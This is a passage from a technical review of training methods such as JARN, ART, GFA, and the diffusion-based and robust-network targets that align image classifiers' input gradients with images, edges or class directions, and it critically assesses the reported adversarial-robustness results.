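Even so, the result limits what one can conclude from Kaur and colleagues' pictures, which started as photographs or as random images that already had the colours and coarse layout of the target class. Judging by Salvatore and colleagues' results, a moderately robust network can have meaningful gradients around natural images and meaningless ones almost everywhere else. The manifold account allows for this, since it describes gradients only on the manifold, where the training images lie.

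## Training the gradient to resemble the input image

Most of the networks described above gained image-like gradients as a by-product of robust training. In late 2019 two groups instead trained networks to have image-like gradients and then tested them for robustness. Their methods and later ones differ in which gradient they align, what they compare it with, and whether they use clean or perturbed images.

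### JARN: a gradient that passes for an image

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Their method, JARN, puts the classifier in the generator's place and treats its loss gradient as the generated image. Each training step runs as follows:

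1. The trainer adds uniform random noise to the image, up to the attack budget at each colour value.
2. The classifier computes the cross-entropy loss and its input gradient.
3. A small extra layer, the adaptor, mixes the three colour values of the gradient at each pixel and squashes the results into the range from −1 to 1. It uses the same weights at every pixel.
4. The discriminator takes in the image and the adapted gradient separately. For each, it outputs the probability that it is a training image.
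5. The trainer updates the weights of all three networks.

If $D$ is the discriminator and $A$ the adaptor, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(A(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}))\big)$$

The discriminator's update raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, and the adaptor's update lowers it. The classifier's update lowers $\mathcal{L} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, with $\lambda = 1$ on CIFAR-10. If the discriminator cannot distinguish gradients from images, it outputs 0.5 for both, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ equals 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. This is the lowest value any classifier can reach against the best possible discriminator.

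JARN uses the adaptor because gradient values and pixel values have different distributions, which would otherwise make them too easy for the discriminator to tell apart. The adaptor also loosens the comparison, since a negative weight can invert a gradient that looks like a photographic negative of the image. JARN therefore accepts a gradient of either sign.

Chan and colleagues prove that the term reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient equals the image. But their proof relies only on the gradients and images having the same distribution, which many other gradients would also satisfy. The discriminator never compares a gradient with the image it came from. If each photograph's gradient were a perfect copy of a different training photograph, and each photograph were copied once, the term would be just as low. In the examples that Chan and colleagues show, the gradients do resemble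 their own images. They also cover more of the picture than those of an adversarially trained network, which concentrate on small regions around the object. The researchers attribute this wider coverage to the classifier needing the extra detail to fool the discriminator.

The table shows their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks with increasing numbers of steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method.

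| Training | Clean | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise only | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| JARN with 1-step adversarial | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

JARN also trains on noisy images, so it should be compared with the network trained with noise alone. Making the gradient resemble the image adds eight points of accuracy over that network under a 20-step attack. This may overstate the benefit, because JARN's accuracy nearly halved between 10 and 20 steps and a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. The adversarially trained network lost only 1.4 points over the same range.

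On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, JARN had 26.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 9.2% for training with noise alone. On MNIST, JARN's accuracy fell from 98.8% on clean images to 98.1% under a 40-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range. Training with noise alone left 0.02% accuracy under the same attack. Such a small drop for JARN under such a large budget is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

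Chan and colleagues tested for masking on CIFAR-10 by computing perturbations on other networks and applying them to JARN. JARN's accuracy was 17.4% under perturbations from a JARN network with different starting weights, slightly higher than its 15.5% under a direct attack. If masking had badly weakened the direct attack, the transferred perturbations should have reduced accuracy further. This is mild evidence against masking, but the work predates AutoAttack.

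The last row of the table may be the most useful. One-step adversarial training alone had 0.01% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Adding JARN made it slightly more accurate than seven-step adversarial training, and the combination took 294 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images), compared with 704 for seven-step training. JARN alone took 217 seconds, and using it for only the last quarter of the epochs gave similar robustness.

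### ART: comparing the gradient with its own image

Attributional Robustness Training, or ART, makes the comparison that JARN's discriminator leaves out. Singh and colleagues take the cosine between the image and a logit gradient, and they do this for two classes at once: the correct class $y$ and the wrong class $r$ with the highest logit. Their alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1 + e^{-(d_r - d_y)}\Big), \qquad d_k = 1 - \cos(\nabla_x z_k,\, x)$$

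This is a soft-margin triplet loss, a type common in face recognition. It has an anchor (here the image), a positive example that should be close to the anchor (the correct class's gradient), and a negative example that should be further away (the rival's gradient). The formula simplifies because $d_r - d_y$ equals the correct class's cosine minus the rival's.

In the two-pixel classifier from the first section, class A is correct for the image at (0.8, 0.4). The gradient of A's logit has a cosine of 0.99 with the image, and the gradient of B's logit has a cosine of 0.80. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{0.80 - 0.99})$, or about 0.60. Equal cosines would give 0.69. Since A's gradient is almost perfectly aligned already, training can lower the loss much further only by turning B's gradient away from the image. If B's cosine fell to −0.5, the loss would be 0.20. The lowest possible loss is 0.13, which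 requires A's gradient to point in the same direction as the image and B's to point in the opposite direction.

The loss depends only on the difference between the cosines, so cosines of 0.19 and 0 would also give a loss of 0.60. A's map would look very little like the image in that case, so a moderately low loss doesn't guarantee an image-like map.

In a ReLU network without biases, a logit's gradient has a positive cosine with the image exactly when the logit is positive. Pushing the rival class's cosine below zero therefore also pushes its logit below zero, so the alignment loss partly duplicates the classification loss. Practical networks have biases, which weaken this overlap but do not necessarily remove it.

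ART measures alignment on perturbed images. For each training image, it picks a random starting point within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and takes three steps of 1.5/255, as in PGD, except that each step raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$ instead of the classification loss. This finds a nearby image $\tilde{x}$ at which the alignment is poor. The trainer then updates the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}(\tilde{x}, y)$$

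with $\lambda = 0.5$. In their tests on CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ improved the stability of the maps and accuracy under attack up to about 0.75, while clean accuracy fell. More than three steps brought no further gain. The classification loss is also computed at $\tilde{x}$, so the network trains on perturbed images throughout, and any robustness it gains may owe something to them as well as to the alignment.

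Each of the three steps differentiates the input gradient with respect to the image, which is why ART needs softplus. Each step is therefore a double backpropagation, and the weight update is a fourth. If each of the four takes the five passes that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count for a gradient penalty, ART needs roughly 20 passes per batch, not counting the rival's gradient. Adversarial training with three PGD steps needs eight, so ART loses the saving in computation that makes gradient penalties attractive.

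Singh and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on how far an attacker can move the saliency map, which uses the L2 distance between gradient and image. In practice, cosine similarity worked much better: 91% of the most important pixels stayed the same under attack, against 68% with the L2 distance. They attribute this to the different scales of images and gradients, which cosine similarity ignores. Adding the rival class's gradient raised the figure only to 93%, so most of ART's effect comes from aligning the correct class's gradient with the image.

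On CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine similarity between the correct class's gradient and the image was higher for a network trained with ART than for an ordinary or an adversarially trained one. The researchers define the loss for pixel values from 0 to 1 but train on normalised images, with the dataset's mean subtracted. A gradient that matches a normalised image is therefore negative wherever the original picture is darker than that mean.

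### Edge regularisation

Edges do not depend on where the pixel scale puts zero, which makes them a more stable target. In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with a penalty that falls as the cosine between a logit gradient and the edge map $e(x)$ from the previous section rises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} = \mathcal{L}_{\cos}\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\; e(x)\big), \qquad t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{z(x)}{0.5}\right)$$

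The class $t$ is drawn at random from the network's own predictions after dividing the logits by 0.5. This doubles the logits, which favours the most likely classes. In the two-pixel example, class A has a probability of 77% but is drawn 92% of the time. The penalty uses clean images and requires no search for an adversarial perturbation.

Whichever class is selected, correct or not, its gradient is trained toward the same target. ART instead pulls the correct class's gradient toward the image and pushes the rival class's gradient away. Sharing a target also affects the loss gradient, which is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. The weights add up to zero, so any pattern that all the logit gradients share cancels out. If training gives every likely class the same edge pattern at the same strength, the loss gradient will contain little of it.

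The measurements fit this account. After edge regularisation, the correlation between the logarithms of the saliency map and of the edge map was +0.61, compared with +0.56 for the adversarially trained network. For the loss gradient, the correlation was +0.39 after edge regularisation and +0.57 after adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the penalty acts on the gradient's direction and not directly on its size. This is true of each logit gradient, but the cancellation could shrink the loss gradient indirectly, so the edge-regularised network's 35% accuracy under AutoAttack does not isolate the effect of direction.

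Two variants of the method failed. When the researchers tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, the cosine was still 0.00 after 27 epochs, possibly because a loss gradient matches the edges only if brightening them raises the scores of the wrong classes more than the score of the correct one, which works against classification.

The other variant aligned the saliency map, meaning the absolute values of the logit gradient. Training did reach its target, but the derivatives flipped between positive and negative from pixel to pixel. Taking absolute values hides these sign changes, so the map showed the object's outlines even though the gradient was jagged and the network was not robust. A viewer who sees only the saliency map can't tell this case from a smoothly aligned gradient.

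The working version needed 128 epochs, compared with 100 for adversarial training. Because it uses five passes per batch rather than eight, it would take about 80% as much computation in total.

### Gradient-Feature Alignment

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, return to the loss gradient, but align it with the image itself. They call the cosine between the two Gradient-Feature Alignment, or GFA. They then extend it to the inside of the network, where each layer outputs a list of numbers called features, $F_i$. The aim is to keep a perturbation from growing as it passes from layer to layer. Backpropagation already produces the gradient of the loss with respect to these features, so the same comparison is possible at every layer:

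$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \sum_i \beta_i\big(1 - \cos(F_i,\, \nabla_{F_i}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight of the penalty at layer $i$. Each training step runs the network forwards on a batch of clean images, runs it backwards once to get the gradients at the chosen layers, adds up the penalties, and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times the compute of a forward pass, plus a little for the cosines. Their estimate is probably too low, because they count differentiating through the gradient as a single pass. By any count, the method takes far less compute than ART.

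*Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) had earlier proposed the same penalty between features and their gradients, but to keep training stable. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a feature vector that points against its own gradient grows longer with each step. The penalty discourages this growth by rewarding a positive cosine between the two.

Lin and colleagues argue for robustness by splitting a perturbation into a part parallel to the image and a part perpendicular to it. They argue that the parallel part mostly strengthens what is already in the image, and that the perpendicular part does the damage. If the loss gradient is parallel to the image, its inner product with any perpendicular perturbation is zero, so a very small perpendicular perturbation leaves the loss almost unchanged. The argument doesn't cover larger perturbations, where the curvature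 of the loss also matters.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1 and squared error in place of cross-entropy. One version applied the penalty to only the first layer, and another applied it to the first three. Training stopped when accuracy and alignment had both reached the desired levels.

On the training images, the cosine at the first layer reached about 0.94 whether the penalty was on one layer or three. On test images it was only 0.47 with one layer and 0.54 with three. An edge-based penalty, included for comparison, had a similar gap, from 0.94 to 0.45. In the one-layer version, the cosine on training images also fell to 0.42 at the second layer and zero at the third.

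The gap matters because an attacker perturbs new images. At a cosine of 0.94, the angle between the gradient and the image is 20 degrees, and about 12% of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the image. At 0.47, the angle is 62 degrees and the perpendicular share is 78%. If 0.47 is typical of test images, the argument about perpendicular perturbations hardly applies to them.

However, an average of 0.47 could have another explanation. Squared error is lowest when an output equals its target, so its gradient reverses direction when the output crosses that target. The network could have learned to keep its outputs on the side that gives a positive cosine for its training images, but still produce outputs on the other side for some test images. If three quarters of the test images had a cosine of 0.94 and the rest had −0.94, the average would also be 0.47, even though every gradient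 would be nearly parallel to its image. Lin and colleagues report only averages, so their results can't distinguish this case from one of weaker alignment. They attribute the gap to noise in the data and the network's failure to learn features that carry over to new images, and they suggest more data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

### Alignment without an alignment term

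Research on a different penalty gives some reason to doubt that augmentation would help. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, add only the size of the logit gradients to the training loss, and prove that this can be enough to align those gradients with the image. They were studying grokking, in which some networks improve long after they have fitted their training data.

In a ReLU network without biases, each logit equals the inner product of the image with the logit's gradient, so any part of the gradient perpendicular to the image increases the gradient's length without changing the logit. Suppose the image is (4, 3) and the logit has to be 24. The gradient (3, 4) gives this logit and has length 5. The gradient (3.84, 2.88), which is 0.96 times the image, gives the same logit with length 4.8. A penalty on length therefore favours the aligned gradient, even though the penalty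 has no cosine similarity term. The theorem extends this to every logit at every training image. Under a limit on the total size of the gradients, in the network with the lowest loss, every gradient is a multiple of the image where it is computed.

This goes further than the manifold account in the previous section, in which penalising the gradient's size removes only the part that lies off the manifold. The difference depends on how closely the images are packed, because the network needs some slope along the manifold to score near neighbours differently. If an image has no near neighbours, the network can remove every part of the gradient except the part in the direction of the image itself.

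Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They call a dataset sparse, for a given type of network, if networks aligned in this way can change the loss on any one image without changing it on the others. An aligned network then works like a bank of matched filters, a tool from radar that compares a signal with stored templates. Here the templates are the training images.

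Their experiments were consistent with this. On a subset of MNIST, more data augmentation led to less alignment, and on CIFAR-10, larger networks aligned more closely with a training set of fixed size. Strong alignment may therefore partly reflect the network treating its training images as isolated points, which would explain why Lin and colleagues' alignment did not carry over to test images. Augmentation might narrow the gap between training and test alignment, but it could do so by lowering alignment on the training images.

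The 2025 experiments used only 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, a setting where the theory should hold. Over 36,000 training steps, alignment rose with the penalty on gradient size and stayed low with weight decay, the usual penalty on the weights. But Walker and colleagues measured alignment on the sum of all the classes' logit gradients, because this is quick to compute. That sum is a poor guide to the predictions, which depend on the differences between classes. Adding the same multiple of the image to every logit gradient would make the sum more image-like without changing those differences.

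### Opposite signs

ART and GFA both align a gradient with the image, but they reward opposite effects. ART's loss falls when scaling the image up raises the correct class's score relative to its rival's. GFA's penalty falls when scaling the image up raises the training loss. (With pixels from 0 to 1, scaling up means brightening. With pixels from −1 to 1, it means more contrast around mid-grey.)

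For two classes and cross-entropy, the loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_y)\big(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_r\big)$$

ART's loss is lowest when $\nabla_x z_y$ is a positive multiple of the image and $\nabla_x z_r$ is a negative multiple. The loss gradient is then a negative multiple of the image, so its cosine with the image is −1 and the GFA penalty is at its maximum of 2.

In less extreme cases, how much GFA and ART conflict depends on the lengths of the gradients. GFA requires the rival's gradient to have a larger inner product with the image than the correct class's, whereas ART compares cosines, which ignore length. Both can be fairly well satisfied if the rival's gradient is long enough. For example, if the cosines are 0.9 for the correct class and 0.5 for the rival, the rival's gradient must be more than 1.8 times as long as the correct class's.

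Even then, the image's inner product with the gradients favours the rival class, so in a ReLU network a correct prediction has to come from the biases. The two-pixel classifier has no biases, and the cosine between its loss gradient and the image is −0.6, which gives a GFA penalty of 1.6. Suppose we swap the weights of its two classes and add a bias, so that $z_A = x_1 + 2x_2 + 1.4$ and $z_B = 3x_1 + x_2$. The prediction for (0.8, 0.4) is still A, by 3.0 to 2.8. The GFA cosine is now +0.6 and the penalty falls to 0.4, while ART's loss rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The lower GFA penalty therefore goes to a classifier that changes its prediction to B if the image becomes 20% brighter, which is the kind of change that Lin and colleagues set aside as harmless.

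Squared error changes the picture. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the network is a ReLU network without biases, then

$$x \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = 2\Big(z_y(z_y - 1) + \sum_{k \ne y} z_k^2\Big)$$

If the wrong classes' outputs are zero and the correct one is 1.1, this is 0.22. The correct output is above its target of 1, so scaling the image up raises both the correct score and the loss, and the two methods agree. If the correct output is 0.9, the result is −0.18 and the methods conflict. With squared error, a network can therefore have a positive GFA cosine on images it classifies correctly, which is impossible with cross-entropy if the network has no biases. The result of about 0.94 on training images may depend on the use of squared error.

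JARN accepts alignment of either sign, while edge regularisation rewards positive alignment for every likely class. Walker and colleagues' 2025 paper supports ART's ordering of the classes. It proves that, when all the logit gradients are multiples of one vector and there are no biases, the network resists L2 attacks best if that vector is the image and the correct class has the largest multiple. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient then points in the opposite direction to the image.

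Lin and colleagues' argument holds whether the cosine between the loss gradient and the image is positive or negative. A perturbation perpendicular to the image is also perpendicular to the image's negative, so a loss gradient with a cosine of −1 protects against it equally well. Replacing the cosine in their penalty with its absolute value, as in Etmann and colleagues' definition of alignment, would preserve the argument and remove the conflict with ART.

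## Training the gradient to point toward a class

An image has the same pixels and edges whichever class a network is scoring, so neither target contains any information about how a cat differs from a dog. A class direction does. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks toward such directions to find out whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust on their own, without training on perturbed images. Their loss is

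$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_k,\; g_k(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is a direction that should make the image $x$ look more like class $k$. The sum covers every class, so each training image needs one target per class.

In the two-pixel example, suppose a typical image of class A is (0.9, 0.3). The direction toward it from (0.8, 0.4) is (0.1, −0.1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the gradient of A's logit. The corresponding cosine for class B was 0.23. The penalty is therefore (1 − 0.45) + (1 − 0.23) = 1.32. It would be 0 for perfect alignment and 4 for perfect opposition.

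### Directions made from training images

The simplest target is a difference between two images, $g_k(x) = r_k - x$, where $r_k$ represents class $k$. Ganz and colleagues tried setting $r_k$ to an arbitrary training image from the class, to the mean of the class's training images, and to the class's nearest neighbour to $x$ among a limited set of samples. They note that the mean can be scaled by a constant to the length of a normal image. This makes the target depend on the pixel scale, unlike a plain difference.

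A difference of this kind is the gradient of a simple function:

$$r_k - x = \nabla_x\Big(-\tfrac12\,\|x - r_k\|^2\Big)$$

If each logit were minus half the squared distance to the class's representative, the penalty would be zero at every image, and the classifier would predict the class with the nearest representative. This is a crude way to recognise photographs when the representative is a single image or a mean, because two pictures of cats can differ in almost every pixel. Nearest-neighbour targets correspond to a more flexible classifier, which compares the image with many examples of each class.

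A network can satisfy the penalty without becoming a template classifier. The cosine constrains only the gradient's direction, so any decreasing function of the distance to the template would satisfy it, and the penalty applies only at the training images. The penalty can still conflict with cross-entropy, which favours correct labels, because distance to a template often gives wrong ones. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to about 80% for all three choices. The diffusion-based target described below reduced accuracy just as much, so crude templates can't fully explain the drop.

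These targets can also conflict with aligning the gradient with the image. Suppose the template for class A is (3, 3) and the image (5, 3) belongs to A. The target for A is (−2, 0), which has a cosine of −0.86 with the image, because the first pixel is brighter than in the template and has to become darker to match it. In general, the cosine is negative whenever $r_k \cdot x$ is less than $\|x\|^2$.

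The conflict is odder than it looks, because adding $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ to every logit removes it:

$$-\tfrac12\|x - r_k\|^2 + \tfrac12\|x\|^2 = r_k \cdot x - \tfrac12\|r_k\|^2$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier with the templates as its weights. Since every logit has changed by the same amount, the softmax probabilities are the same as before, but the logit gradients are very different:

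| | Distance logits | Linear logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | −2 and −17 | 15 and 0 |
| Gradient of A's logit | (−2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Cosine of that gradient with the image | −0.86 | 0.97 |
| ART's alignment loss | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Class-direction penalty | 0 | 2.19 |

ART's loss is lower for the linear version, and the class-direction penalty is lower for the other. Yet the two classifiers agree on every image, so an attack that fools one also fools the other. Neither penalty can therefore measure robustness by itself. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed more generally in 2021 that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. If these penalties make real networks more robust, it must be because of how training satisfies them.

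Ganz and colleagues' two-dimensional toy dataset suggests one such mechanism. All its points lie on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, in clusters that alternate between two classes. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly but placed its decision boundary very close to the line, so a small step off the line could change the prediction. A point's nearest neighbours are also on the line, so a gradient trained to point toward them runs along it. Training the gradient this way moved the boundary away from the points, and accuracy under attack rose from zero to 75.5%. The attack had an L2 budget of 15, and neighbouring clusters were about 45 apart, so it could not turn a point of one class into a genuine point of the other.

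Averaging a photograph of a dog with one of a horse produces a double exposure, and Ganz and colleagues saw a similar ghosting effect when they displayed their picture-difference targets. The difference between two photographs also includes their backgrounds. If the representative horse stands in a green field, the penalty is lower for a network whose horse score rises when the background turns green.

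*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) had already used a cosine loss with pairs that avoid much of this problem. The second example in each pair is a minimal edit of the first that changes its label, such as a photograph with the relevant object masked out. The loss aligns the gradient of one class's logit with the difference between the two examples, using features from a pre-trained network instead of pixels. It was meant to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, not resistance to attack. One test used questions about images in which the usual links between wording and answer no longer held. Training on the edited examples without the loss gave 46.0% accuracy, and adding the loss raised this to 46.8%. Minimal edits seem a better target in principle, but someone has to make them or annotate the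 relevant object.

### Directions from a diffusion model

Ganz and colleagues' fourth target comes from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Given a class label, it can also estimate $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid k)$, the direction in which the image becomes more probable as a member of class $k$. Bayes' rule connects these to a classifier:

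$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{p(x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product and quotient into a sum and difference. Since $p(k)$ does not depend on the image, it disappears on differentiation:

$$\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid k) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The target is therefore the class-conditional score minus the unconditional one. The subtraction should cancel irrelevant backgrounds, as in Srinivas and colleagues' account of the best possible classifier. Ganz and colleagues obtained both scores from one diffusion network by training it with an extra label meaning "no class".

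Diffusion models work on noisy images, so the method needs a noise level. A formula in Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, helps to explain the choice. If the possible images are the training images plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score at a noisy image $\tilde{x}$ is $(m(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Here $m$ is a weighted average of the training images, with larger weights for those closer to $\tilde{x}$. Writing $m_k$ for the average over class $k$ alone and subtracting gives

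$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p(k \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{m_k(\tilde{x}) - m(\tilde{x})}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a class has two training images, (3, 3) and (1, 7), and the noisy image is (5, 3). With $\sigma = 2$, the closer image gets 97% of the weight, so $m_k$ is (2.9, 3.1). With $\sigma = 10$ it gets only 53%, and $m_k$ is (2.1, 4.9), close to the class mean of (2, 5).

The diffusion target at very high noise is the class mean minus the mean of all the images, whatever the input. At very low noise, it points from the image to its nearest neighbour in the class. The targets built from means and neighbours are therefore close to the diffusion target at these two noise extremes.

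A trained diffusion network behaves differently at low noise levels because it does not simply memorise its training images. With almost no noise to remove, it restores nearly the same picture with or without a label. Ganz and colleagues found that the scores with and without the label were almost identical at these levels, and the difference between them was visually meaningless. At high noise levels, they found that the targets were unrelated to the image. They chose a medium level, where the targets concentrated on the object and showed features of the new class, such as a horse's.

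This choice relies on $\log p(k \mid x)$ being about the same for the clean image and its noisy copy. Another problem arises when the probability of the correct class is close to 1. The true gradient of its log-probability is then close to zero, so small errors in the diffusion model can determine the direction of the difference. The cosine does not depend on length, so training gives this unreliable direction the same weight as any other.

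Ganz and colleagues checked the result by altering images toward a chosen class, much as Kaur and colleagues had. Features of that class appeared with all four targets but not with ordinary training. This check relies on visual judgement and does not measure how well the gradients match their targets on new images, where Lin and colleagues found that image alignment fell sharply. All four targets also raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the diffusion target raised it most.

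The diffusion target, however, is somewhat related to robust training. It approximates the gradient of the ideal classifier for noisy images, and randomised smoothing also relies on a classifier that copes with noise. Targets made from pairs of training images have no such connection, so they better test whether alignment alone makes a classifier robust.

Covering every class also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 needs 500,000 targets, and for CIFAR-100 the researchers used a random ten of the 100 classes at each training step. They measured their method as 2.13 times faster than seven-step adversarial training, not counting the hours needed to train the diffusion model. But they timed it with one image per batch, which leaves a graphics processor with spare capacity. Differentiating through ten class gradients takes at least 20 backward passes, while seven-step adversarial training takes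 about 16 forward and backward passes in total, so the advantage may disappear with normal batch sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose edge target needs only one gradient per image, describe the benefit of the class-direction targets on a 200-class dataset as small.

### Targets from a robust network

Adversarially trained networks are another source of meaningful gradients. In Interpretation Regularization, Noack and colleagues train a new network to imitate a robust one's saliency maps, using only the correct class:

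$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x z_y,\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m\,\|\nabla_x z_y\|$$

Here $I(x)$ is the target map, $\lambda_d$ weights the gradient's direction and $\lambda_m$ weights its magnitude. The best targets came from SmoothGrad, which averaged the logit gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image. The researchers set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, leaving only the strongest features.

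They compared these targets with plain gradients from the same robust network, with both kinds of map from an ordinary network, and with robust SmoothGrad maps with shuffled pixels. They also compared them with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the size of all the logit gradients and ignores their direction. They aimed for similar validation losses on clean images to make differences under attack easier to interpret. The table gives percentage accuracy, with 40-step PGD for the attacks.

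| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, L-infinity 0.2 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, L2 80/255 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled targets | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary network, plain gradient | 98.1 | 50.2 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary network, SmoothGrad | 98.0 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
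| Robust network, plain gradient | 98.1 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| Robust network, SmoothGrad | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| The robust network itself | 99.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

Most of the gain against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 does not require a meaningful target. Shuffled maps raised accuracy from 12% to 58%, about the same as Jacobian regularisation, and the best maps added only five or six points. Noack and colleagues attribute the effect of shuffled maps to smaller gradients, which the magnitude term encourages regardless of the target. Against the L-infinity attack, small gradients helped very little, and most of the gain came from the robust network's maps.

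The gradient's direction seems to matter as well as its size. Jacobian regularisation produced smaller gradients than the robust targets did but was less effective against every attack. In a further MNIST experiment, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of each target's pixels. Shuffling more pixels made the network's gradients smaller but also lowered its accuracy under attack.

The researchers conclude that interpretable gradients are crucial for robustness, but shuffling makes a map almost impossible to predict from the image as well as unreadable, and the networks matched their targets less closely as shuffling increased. A fairer control would be an unreadable map that a network can still learn. The tuning also favoured the robust targets, since the researchers chose $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ for the robust network's plain gradients and reused the values for every other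 map.

Their best evidence that the method does more than copy a robust network is that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than plain gradients. On MNIST, the new network outperformed the network that supplied its maps under an L-infinity attack of 0.3, by 11.5% to 5.5%. But the source network had been trained against L2 attacks, and it still did better against those, by 89.9% to 85.3%. SmoothGrad's advantage also has another possible explanation. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of the averaged logit, so the target is the saliency map of a smoothed network, which may be more robust than the original. Setting weak values to zero also makes the map sparse, which helps against L-infinity attacks.

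### Robustness transfer through input gradients

Chan, Tay and Ong, three of the researchers behind JARN, adapted its discriminator to the same purpose. In input gradient adversarial matching, or IGAM, the discriminator compares the loss gradient of a new "student" network with that of a robust "teacher". Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, start with a teacher that someone has adversarially trained on a different dataset. They replace its last layer, train that layer briefly on clean images from the new dataset, and freeze the whole network. The student then trains on clean images with

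$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_s - \nabla_x\mathcal{L}_t\|^2$$

where $s$ is the student and $t$ the teacher. Unlike JARN's discriminator, the last term compares each gradient with the right target for the same image. The two networks need not have the same architecture or image size. For an MNIST teacher and a CIFAR-10 student, for instance, the researchers averaged the three colour values and cropped the pictures before giving them to the teacher.

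One CIFAR-10 student, whose teacher was trained on Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set of small photographs), was 43.0% accurate under a 100-step attack at 8/255, compared with 45.3% for seven-step adversarial training. The student was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 88.7% against 87.3%. After its last layer was retrained, the teacher reached only 77.2% on clean images and 22.5% under attack, so the student had clearly learned more than to copy the teacher's predictions.

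The MNIST teacher was 33.4% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.12% accurate under a 20-step attack, yet its student reached 93.6% and 43.5%. The student could hardly have inherited robust predictions that its teacher lacked. The student's accuracy was 63.6% after five attack steps and 56.9% after ten, and this steep fall suggests that an attack longer than 20 steps would have lowered it further. In another version of IGAM, which used a trained filter to enlarge the images, accuracy fell from 32.4% at 20 steps to 18.7% at 100. These results predate AutoAttack, and gradient masking could account for part of them.

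The theoretical argument for transfer is also incomplete. Chan and colleagues reason that matching gradients gives the student the teacher's image alignment, and with it the same bound on the distance to the decision boundary. But that bound, from Etmann and colleagues, is an upper bound, so the actual distance can be far smaller.

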